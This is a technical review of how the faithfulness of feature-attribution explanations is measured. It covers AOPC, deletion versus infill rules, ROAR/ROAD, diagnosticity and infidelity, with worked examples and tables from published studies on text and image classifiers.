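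$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score for the altered one and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty text. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of these random sets that it beats.

Their worked example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the top-ranked words. The full text scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so NSR is 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. Infilling them instead gives a score of 0.61, so NSR is 0.39, and the win rate is 68%.

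Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English data sets, using 500 texts from each. They compared attributions based on gradients with attributions based on attention weights, which control how much each token affects the processing of others. The largest gap between deletion and infill was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. The gradient's win rate was about 83% under both, so attention ranked slightly ahead of it under deletion but far behind it under infill.

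Such a large gap was unusual; the median for attention on short texts was 1.7 points. In 5 of 28 cases, changing the rule moved attention's win rate across 55%, the threshold for counting as evidence of faithfulness. Infill sometimes gave the higher win rate, as it did for most models on long film reviews, where Llama 3.2's rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infill.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, data set and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, so the explanation did worse than random tokens more often than it did better. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave their highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Half of the 18 win rates were only slightly short, between 45 and 50%.

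Raw scores can look good despite such failures because removing almost anything damages the input. Basu and Chakraborty also applied the test to steps in a model's written reasoning. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered commonsense questions, its explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which looks excellent, but a win rate of 19%.

Infill keeps the text at its original length. They present it as a more natural alternative to deletion, but it turns their example into "gorgeous a seductive an", which doesn't seem natural. Mask tokens did not help with GPT-2, an older model that never saw them in training. On 100 film-review sentences, attention's win rate was 59.8% under deletion but about 13% with either of two placeholder tokens.

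Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results under both rules and treating the gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Each score takes about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement because it uses 50 random sets. One model and data set took about 15 minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card, but they have not validated that the procedure scales to models of 70 billion parameters or more.

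### Can a strange input be a fair test?

A trained model is a fixed function that gives an output for every input, however unusual. Hase and colleagues point out that when an evaluator replaces some features and the model's score falls, there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model. Basu and Chakraborty argue similarly that an auditor needs to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model as deployed, and should leave the model unchanged.

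An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran to show the need for retraining also shows the strength of this reply. They generated data with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d \eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features carry any trace of $z$. All 16 contain the same, much stronger noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, it held steady until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

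But the other 12 features contain the shared noise $\eta$, so a linear model can use them to estimate it and subtract it from the four informative features. The 12 features carry no information about the label by themselves, but the fitted model depends on them, and a test of faithfulness should reflect that dependence. Retraining instead measures what the data contain.

Hase and colleagues still reject unfamiliar inputs, for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but the model's output on an unfamiliar input can depend on the random seed used in training. Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and each prediction is explained by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. If "superb"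 scores 0.95, and the mask token scores 0.5 with one seed and 0.9 with another, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb".

The reply supports only a narrow claim, that putting a particular substitute in a particular place changes the model's output by the measured amount. To conclude that the model relied on the original feature, an evaluator must also assume that the substitute has little effect of its own. *A Unified Study* shows, with isolated pixels, that this effect can be large. Comparing an explanation with random removals corrects for the effect only if the random removals make the input as strange as the explanation's removals do.

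### Retraining and cheaper repairs

Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy. For each explanation method, they compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified training images. Better attributions should make accuracy on the modified test images fall further. Because the new networks are trained on images containing the fill, it should no longer be out of distribution at test time.

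Training new networks on modified data takes a great deal of computation. To test 18 estimators on three image collections, Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified data sets and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

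ROAR has weaknesses besides the compute it requires. The retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an attribution picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, the gap has the outline of a bird, and the retrained network can learn to recognise it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak strongly affects the results.

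Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. It needs no retraining and uses up to 99% less computation. But the gain in consistency may not carry over to other settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that ROAD did no better than simple baselines on a more varied set of models and data.

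Qiu and colleagues keep the strange inputs but give them less weight. They multiply the model's probability for each altered image by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1, which estimates how closely the image resembles the training data. This reduces false confidence on strange images, but it cannot correct a probability that fell because the image was strange, since multiplying by a number below 1 lowers it further.

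### Training the model on masked inputs

A model can also be trained to handle missing tokens before its predictions are explained. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacement rules.

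The explanation scores changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, one method tried many random sets of words and kept the best as its explanation. Its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points on the ordinary model and 31.6 on the model trained with gaps. LIME's fell less, from 52.0 to 36.3, which moved it ahead of the random search, although the margins of error overlap.

Hase and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had made the metric too easy to satisfy. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained on texts with most of the words missing may also have learned to rely less on any single word, which should lower its comprehensiveness even if the unfamiliarity had no effect. The two scores come from different models, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

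The mismatch with the original model disappears if the developer deploys the retrained version, as Hase and colleagues' recommendation implies, but an outside auditor usually can't require that. According to Basu and Chakraborty, F-Fidelity, a framework that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs for evaluation, takes hours for each data set, while their own test takes minutes.

### Separating the rule from the ranking

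Blücher and colleagues change the score instead of the model. They first measured how much the ranking of explanation methods depends on the set-up. They ranked several standard methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images under 40 set-ups, which combined the five replacement rules in the table with four patch sizes and two networks. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant patches were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. In one comparison of three methods, with the most relevant patches removed first, integrated gradients ranked highest when the fill was a training image and lowest when it was diffusion. Under the harshest replacement rules, the random order beat established methods.

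The random baseline explains much of this. Let $B$ be the average height of the curve for random removal, and let $M$ and $L$ be the average heights for most relevant first and least relevant first, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A good explanation should make $M$ lower than $B$ and $L$ higher, so its two gains over chance are

$$B - M \le B, \qquad L - B \le 1 - B$$

If a harsh fill destroys the image almost at once, $B$ might be 0.1. No explanation can then gain more than 0.1 when the most relevant patches are removed first, so small chance differences decide the ranking. A gentle fill with a high $B$ limits the gain in the same way when the least relevant patches are removed first. Adding the two gains cancels $B$ and leaves $L - M$, the area between the two removal curves, which Zhou and Shah also use.

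With the combined score, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the score across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate gains. An evaluator can therefore use simple inpainting, which takes far less computation than diffusion, but must also compute a second curve.

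Agreement between set-ups does not prove that the shared ranking is right. The experiment also removed one source of disagreement in advance by averaging each attribution within patches, so the methods could no longer vary in how finely they scattered isolated pixels. This variation had a large effect in *A Unified Study*.

### Choosing the settings to suit a method

Blücher and colleagues warn that a researcher could make any method look best by picking the set-up that favours it. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried this with layer-wise relevance propagation, KernelSHAP and saliency (the size of the gradient), scoring each by the area under the perturbation curve, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, saliency scored best (20.23) and relevance propagation worst (25.19) when the fill was uniform noise. When the fill was blurring, relevance propagation scored best (19.31), ahead of saliency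 (22.96). Both fills are common in published work, so neither choice would look suspicious.

They then searched for the settings that most favoured a chosen method over the other two. The options were three step sizes, three fills and whether to normalize the attributions. On a set of chest X-rays, this small search was enough to make each of the three methods the winner in turn:

| Settings chosen to favour | Relevance propagation | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
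|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| relevance propagation | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Some of the winning margins are slim, and the search did not always succeed. On ImageNet, saliency still ranked first whichever method Wickstrøm and colleagues tried to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.8 to less than 0.5.

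A researcher can bias the result without searching or meaning to. Methods such as Shapley values need their own replacement rule to compute the attribution, and they score better when the test uses the same rule. In Blücher and colleagues' test with simple inpainting, Shapley values had a combined score of 0.47 when computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. Both beat layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.35, so matching the rules did not change which method won, though it could in a closer comparison.

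Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. Across their four data sets, relevance propagation scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, on a scale where 0 is best. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between the first two means little. Averaging leaves less room for manipulation, but it requires a full evaluation for every combination of settings, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

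## How AOPC ranks explanation methods and how far the ranking can be trusted

To rank explanation methods, an evaluator fixes the replacement rule and the other settings, then runs every method on the same model and inputs. The evaluator computes an AOPC score for each attribution and averages each method's scores. The method with the highest average ranks first, and comparing it with the random baseline shows whether it beats chance.

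Because the methods share their inputs, the evaluator can subtract one method's score from another's on each input before averaging. AOPC scores often vary more from input to input than from method to method, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. Take two methods and four images:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
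| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.05 |

Each method's average has a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to tell A and B apart from their averages alone. The input-by-input differences between A and B vary much less, so their average has a standard error of 0.004 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.06. With larger samples, an evaluator can get the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing inputs at random with replacement and recomputing the average difference each time. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

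Small samples can mislead even when the comparison is fair. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions for features inside a model and reports that results shifted with the random seed, so a single draw of 20 from a pool of 116 was not enough to support a claim about faithfulness.

A paper that compares methods on equal terms can also find that its own does worse than others. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces the explanation method of that name, plots deletion curves for four methods with the same model, test set, replacement values and removal schedule. The new method's curve fell more gradually at first than those of two other methods, and the paper warns against presenting it as superior on this test.

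### The first ranking

Samek and colleagues first used AOPC to compare three explanation methods: layer-wise relevance propagation; sensitivity, which is the size of the gradient at each pixel; and deconvolution, which sends the output backwards through the network and discards negative values on the way.

The experiment used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. One network classified the ImageNet pictures, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. The 100 highest-ranked regions of each image were filled with random noise.

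Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second, clearly above the random baseline. Sensitivity came last, and on SUN397 it fell below random. With the same network on MIT Places, it did better than random, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs differ from the network's training images, so the gradient there describes a part of the function that was not properly trained. That is plausible, but the two collections differ in other ways, and the experiment does not show which difference is responsible.

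The lead over random was much larger on ImageNet than on the scenes. A cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere, so even random removals delete some of it. The size of the lead therefore depends on both the images and the explanation method.

All five researchers had also helped to develop relevance propagation. They argue that the test does not favor it, because region removal does not rely on relevance propagation's rule for sharing out the output score. They also used other researchers' trained classifiers unchanged, which they think put their method at a slight disadvantage. But they acknowledge that sensitivity "targets a slightly different problem", since it describes what would change the output and not what produced it. Sensitivity's low rank may partly reflect that mismatch.

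### What the average hides

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how consistent such rankings are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and scored attributions for all 10,000 test images. They compared four explanation methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. They averaged the scores of 100 random pixel orders for the random baseline.

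When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the top-ranked method depended on the colours that replaced them. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first with the average colour, and SHAP, a Shapley-value method, ranked first with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of relevance propagation, did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

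An edge detector uses no information about the network, so its success must come from the test. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting these over with another flat colour removes little information that the network uses. For the methods with negative scores, removing the lowest-scored pixels first should raise the output by taking away the supposed counterevidence, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, these methods did beat random removal.

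The averages themselves were precise, with very narrow confidence intervals, but the scores behind them varied widely. To measure whether individual images agreed on the ranking, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image ranks the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for AOPC was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, which most images ranked low. Without it, the highest value was 0.37 with the average colour as the fill and 0.13 with random colours when the most relevant pixels went first.

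An average can be precise even when alpha is low. If method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images, A almost certainly wins more often in general, but it is only slightly more likely than B to win on the next image. The average is therefore useful to a developer choosing one method for a whole data set, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the explanation of a single prediction.

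The methods tended to score high on the same images, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 when the most relevant pixels were perturbed first. Because of this correlation, paired comparisons are much more precise than comparisons of separate averages. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one task, and they present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general rule.

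### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah compared five explanation methods on RoBERTa by deleting words from film-review sentences that averaged 19 words. They then added a sixth method that searches directly for the word ranking with the best score.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share of words removed before the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|
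| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

Some of these gaps are large, but integrated gradients and occlusion differ by only 0.016, and their order reverses under sufficiency. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer either.

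A 19-word sentence has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible rankings, far too many to try. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency are sums over removal steps, so a partial ranking already has a partial score. Zhou and Shah use these partial scores in a beam search, with the difference between the two measures as the target. The search tries each word in first place and keeps the highest-scoring candidates, up to a fixed number called the beam size. It then extends each candidate with each remaining word in turn, again keeps the best, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence.

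Keeping more than one candidate can help the search find a better order. Suppose feature 1 adds 3 to the output, and features 2 and 3 add 10, but only when both are present. A search that keeps only the best candidate starts with feature 1, because neither of the others does anything alone. Putting the features back in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 3, 3 and 13, which total 19. The order 2, 3, 1 gives 0, 10 and 13, which total 23. A search that also keeps feature 2 as a candidate after the first step finds the second order.

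On the film reviews, a beam size of 1 reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 in 0.38 seconds, while LIME reached 0.682 in 4.75 seconds. A beam size of 100 reached 0.740 in 4.37 seconds. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who defines a good explanation by these measures has no reason to use LIME or the others.

Conversely, for any explanation method, someone can define a metric that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own output. Occlusion is certain to rank first on a metric that compares attribution scores with the effect of deleting each word alone, because occlusion defines its scores by that effect. Evaluators of predictions avoid this problem by withholding the correct labels from the model. AOPC has no hidden labels, so an explanation method can optimize its own score by querying the same model on the same altered inputs as the evaluator.

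#### Does the search only exploit the metric?

One worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people optimize it. A search could find quirks of the classifier that raise the score without revealing much about how the classifier works. Zhou and Shah offer several replies.

The first check compared the methods on other metrics. The search flipped the classifier's decision by removing a smaller share of words than any other method needed, and removing only its top word flipped the decision nearly as often as with LIME and occlusion. This is limited reassurance, because these metrics also delete words from the same sentences and query the same classifier.

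Next, they added random noise to the rankings. If the search had relied on words that matter only in one particular partly deleted sentence, a slight reshuffle should sharply lower its score. Its comprehensiveness fell a little faster than that of the other methods, but stayed higher even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

Zhou and Shah ran the most independent check by planting evidence in the reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then inserted or replaced words to match the labels, so a new classifier could succeed only by using those words. A good attribution should rank those words at the top. Across six versions of this test, the search found the largest share of planted words in one, tied for first in two and trailed in three. When Zhou and Shah planted whole sentences in every review, the search found 67% of the planted words, while the plain gradient,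 the weakest real method on comprehensiveness, found 70%.

These results make serious overfitting unlikely, but they also show that the lead on comprehensiveness mostly disappears when the right answer is known. The rise in score from 0.682 to 0.740 may not mean that the explanations are better.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues view optimizing the score less favourably. They cite 2024 work by Wang and Wang in which the optimized removal sequences changed the prediction as much as possible but departed from an explanation's purpose of reflecting how the model behaves.

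Researchers still use the curves as an optimization target. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce attributions for an image classifier. At each training step they draw a random number $k$, keep the $k$ pixels that the second network ranks highest, and mask the rest. They adjust the second network so that the classifier's output on the masked image stays close to its output on the original. Since $k$ is random, the average over many steps approximates the area under the insertion curve. After training, the second network explains a new image without a separate search.

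Møller and colleagues also prove that if the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n + 1$, then the first $n$ features of the ranking with the largest area are the best set of that size, for every $n$. The small example above breaks this condition, because the best single feature is 1 and the best pair is 2 and 3. A ranking that starts with 1 cannot have 2 and 3 as its first two features, so the ranking with the largest area misses at least one of these best sets.

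They report that their attributions also do well on measures they did not optimize, and that randomizing the classifier's parameters changes the attributions, as it should. This second test is useful here because the edge detector would fail it.

### Telling real attributions from random ones

Every real method in Zhou and Shah's table beat random rankings on comprehensiveness. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, use that kind of gap to test the metrics themselves. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

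$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful.

It is difficult to find pairs where the better explanation is known. Chan and colleagues generated $u$ with a real method, chosen at random from LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of the gradient and integrated gradients. They generated $v$ by giving every word a random score. They built 8,000 pairs for each of three text collections and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN). They also counted the forward passes each metric needs per explanation.

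| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does the probability rise as more important words return? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation of scores with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
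| Does removing the top word flip the decision? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness came first on both classifiers. It also needed much less computation than the metrics closest to it in accuracy, except sufficiency, because it uses five cutoffs regardless of text length. The lowest-scoring metric falls far below 50% because removing one word rarely changes the classifier's decision. The metric therefore usually gives both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure to prefer the real one.

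The 76.7% accuracy means that comprehensiveness gave the random scores the better result in nearly a quarter of the BERT pairs, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. Each of these comparisons uses a single text, and an average over many texts is much more dependable. An error rate of that size is a serious limitation for checking one explanation at a time, which Chan and colleagues give as a use for such metrics.

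But it is an error rate only if the real attribution was always the better one. Chan and colleagues consider this very likely, since real methods use information about the model and random scores do not. They prove that the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ if the assumption fails for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs. They presume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it.

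The assumption affects how to read the result. Suppose comprehensiveness picks the better explanation 90% of the time, but one real attribution in six is worse than its random partner. It would then prefer the real attribution in

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 10\% = 76.7\%$$

of pairs, exactly the figure for BERT. The experiment cannot distinguish this good metric with some bad attributions from a weaker metric with none.

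Other results suggest that bad attributions are not rare. Sensitivity fell below random on SUN397, as did about a third of Basu and Chakraborty's English results under deletion. These findings also come from removal tests, so citing them against the assumption is partly circular.

Tests with ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, also rated several popular methods no better than random, but Cai and colleagues trace part of that result to negative scores. Stripes may get a negative score for "tiger" because they fit "zebra" even better. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves the stripes in the picture, and a retrained network can learn to recognize tigers from them. In one illustration with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues instead removed the 90% of features with the largest absolute scores. The retrained network's accuracy fell 6% below its accuracy after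 random removal, so in this case the attributions were better than random at identifying useful features.

Even if the assumption holds, telling a method's scores from random ones is an easy test. Evaluators usually want to choose between methods such as LIME and SHAP, and a metric that passes the test may still rank those two wrongly. LIME and occlusion also compute their scores by deleting words, as comprehensiveness does, which may make their scores easier to tell from random ones with that metric than the scores of methods that work differently. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) keeps the idea of diagnosticity but edits the model, and extends the test to natural-language explanations.

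### When the exact gradient scores like noise

Chan and colleagues also suggest getting explanations that are certain to be faithful from a transparent model, such as linear regression. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Directed Prediction Change* and found that a deletion test can give a correct explanation almost the same score as random numbers.

A linear model has two natural explanations. The gradient lists the weights, which give the effect of a small change in each feature. The contributions multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a baseline, so together they account for the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. The two explanations differ in general, but they are the same in the linear example of the earlier sections because every feature equals 1 and the baseline is 0.

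Suppose $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, with the input at (−1, 1) and a baseline of 0. The gradient is (3, 1), so it ranks $x_1$ first. The contributions are −3 and 1, so they rank $x_2$ first. In the gradient's order, setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the output from −2 to 1, and setting $x_2$ to 0 then lowers it to 0, for an average drop of −2.5. In the contributions' order, the output goes from −2 to −3 and then to 0, for an average drop of −0.5. A random order averages −1.5, so the gradient scores worse than chance even though it describes the model exactly.

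Iselborn and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that, for every set of features, the attributions add up to the change in output when the baseline replaces that set. Then no other attribution can score higher on the deletion test, provided the ranking stays consistent as features are removed. On linear models, integrated gradients meets the condition, and so does DeepLiftSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values.

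Their experiments used credit records with 20 features and photographs of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each. They scored attributions by a weighted area between the curves for the two removal orders. On the linear models, the gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers. On the neural networks, integrated gradients consistently scored lower without the step that multiplies by the distance to the baseline.

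The replacement rule contributes to this result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for a linear model, integrated gradients, occlusion and gradient times input are all optimal when the test sets removed features to zero. When the test adds uniform noise instead, the effect of each removal depends on the feature's weight, not its original value, and the plain gradient becomes optimal in their analysis. Subtracting one removal curve from the other may not solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues tested Blücher and colleagues' combined score with more methods and fills and found it less stable than the original experiment suggested.

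Iselborn and colleagues propose a corrected score for explanations like the gradient. If a removal step changes feature $i$ by $\Delta x_i$ and the output by $\Delta f$, they multiply the change in output by two signs:

$$\operatorname{sign}(a_i) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i) \cdot \Delta f$$

The product is positive whenever the output moves in the direction that the attribution $a_i$ predicts for that change. In the example, replacing $x_1$ raises both the feature and the output, as its positive gradient predicts, so the step counts as 3 in the gradient's favour. But the correction does not adjust for how far each feature moved. If $x_1$ were −0.1, replacing it would count as only 0.3, less than the step for $x_2$, and the gradient's ranking would again look wrong.

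With this correction, the gradient scored well above the other methods on the linear models. DeepLiftSHAP, which was optimal under the ordinary test, often scored below random on the credit records. Both methods are exact for a linear model, but each scored poorly on the test designed for the other. A low AOPC can therefore mean that the explanation and the test measure different things.

Before this correction, an evaluator who wanted to test gradient-like explanations would typically have used infidelity. It applies many small random changes $I$ to the input, and compares the change in output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the change that occurs:

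$$\mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \big( \phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)] \big)^2 \Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. Unlike AOPC, infidelity uses the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. It also depends on which random changes the evaluator draws. On the skin-lesion images, Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model evaluations per attribution, because with fewer, sampling noise hid the differences between methods. Their corrected score uses no random sampling and needed 40 evaluations, one for each of 20 removal steps in two orders. It ran about eight times faster on average. The ordinary deletion score comes from the same 40 evaluations, so an evaluator can compute both without running the model again.

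The corrected score only partly agrees with infidelity. Across all methods except LIME, the strength of the rank correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, depending on the model. Among 729 LIME settings for the credit network, those that scored better on one measure tended to score worse on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to infidelity, whose values barely differed between settings, but without a known right answer, we can't tell from the disagreement which measure was wrong.

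### Criteria that reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model for which each of three standard criteria ranks a different attribution first. The model has four features, and its output is 20 when all are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The features interact, so the effect of removing a pair is not the sum of these numbers, and the output is 0 when only one feature remains. The table shows three attributions, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed for the two highest-ranked features. The last column adds AOPC for the same model, averaged over all four removal steps, excluding step 0.

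| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | AOPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 | **16.5** |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 14.5 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** | 15.25 |

The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is 0. Its top two features have little effect without the others, so its sufficiency is the worst of the three. It ranks first under AOPC and last under comprehensiveness, although the two metrics differ only in how many removal steps they count. Removing feature 1 causes an immediate 12-point drop, which a test of only the top pair misses.

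Such reversals also occur with real classifiers. Chan and colleagues compared attributions from four methods for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's ranked last on sufficiency but first on the share of words needed to flip the decision. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that the comparison between attributions computed for one input and those computed for the whole data set also depended on the measure. After controlling for how active the features were, the single-input attributions were still better at predicting the direction of an effect, but they were no longer better at ranking effects by importance, and in one of the two experiments they were worse.

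Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements are not measurement errors around one true value. They say a faithfulness criterion has three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. AOPC's choices test whether disturbing the higher-ranked features lowers the score quickly. An attribution could instead be meant to predict the size of each effect, or to identify features that are enough to support the output. The attribution alone doesn't show which of these is meant, so the evaluator has to justify the choice of criterion by how people will use the attribution.

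American lenders must send rejected applicants a notice that gives the reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. Because the notice should show applicants where they fell short, that profile should be of someone near the approval threshold, not an outstanding candidate.

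The purpose is less helpful when factors interact. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice.

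That notice would not score highest on AOPC, but the one that does also has a problem. Removing the factors in Shapley order gives drops of 3, 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5, an average of 6.875. The best possible average is 7.5, and one way to reach it is to put credit history first and credit use last, because removing credit use changes nothing once credit history is gone. A notice based on this order would name credit history and late payments, so an applicant whose recorded credit use was wrong would have no reason to check it. Ranking each factor by its effect alone would fix this case but fail in another that Shanklin and colleagues describe. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

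## Comparing scores between models and inputs

Researchers also use AOPC to compare models, for example to argue that a new way of training a classifier makes it easier to explain. But a model whose explanations average 0.40 may still have worse explanations than one whose explanations average 0.25, because the range of possible scores depends on the model and the input. On the same short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the best score any feature order could reach was around 0.3 for one language model and around 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

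Edin and colleagues found eleven papers that compare AOPC across models. One is Hase and colleagues' study of replacement rules, in which comprehensiveness fell after the model had trained on texts with missing words. Edin and colleagues did not rerun the studies, so nobody knows which conclusions would change.

### Four small models with different ranges

The linear model from the earlier sections, with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, scores 0.75 with its true attributions. Edin and colleagues compare it with a second linear model:

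$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every feature equals 1, this model also outputs 1, and its true attributions are again its weights. Removing the features with the largest weight first gives drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one feature. Its sufficiency is also better, at 0.35 compared with 0.50.

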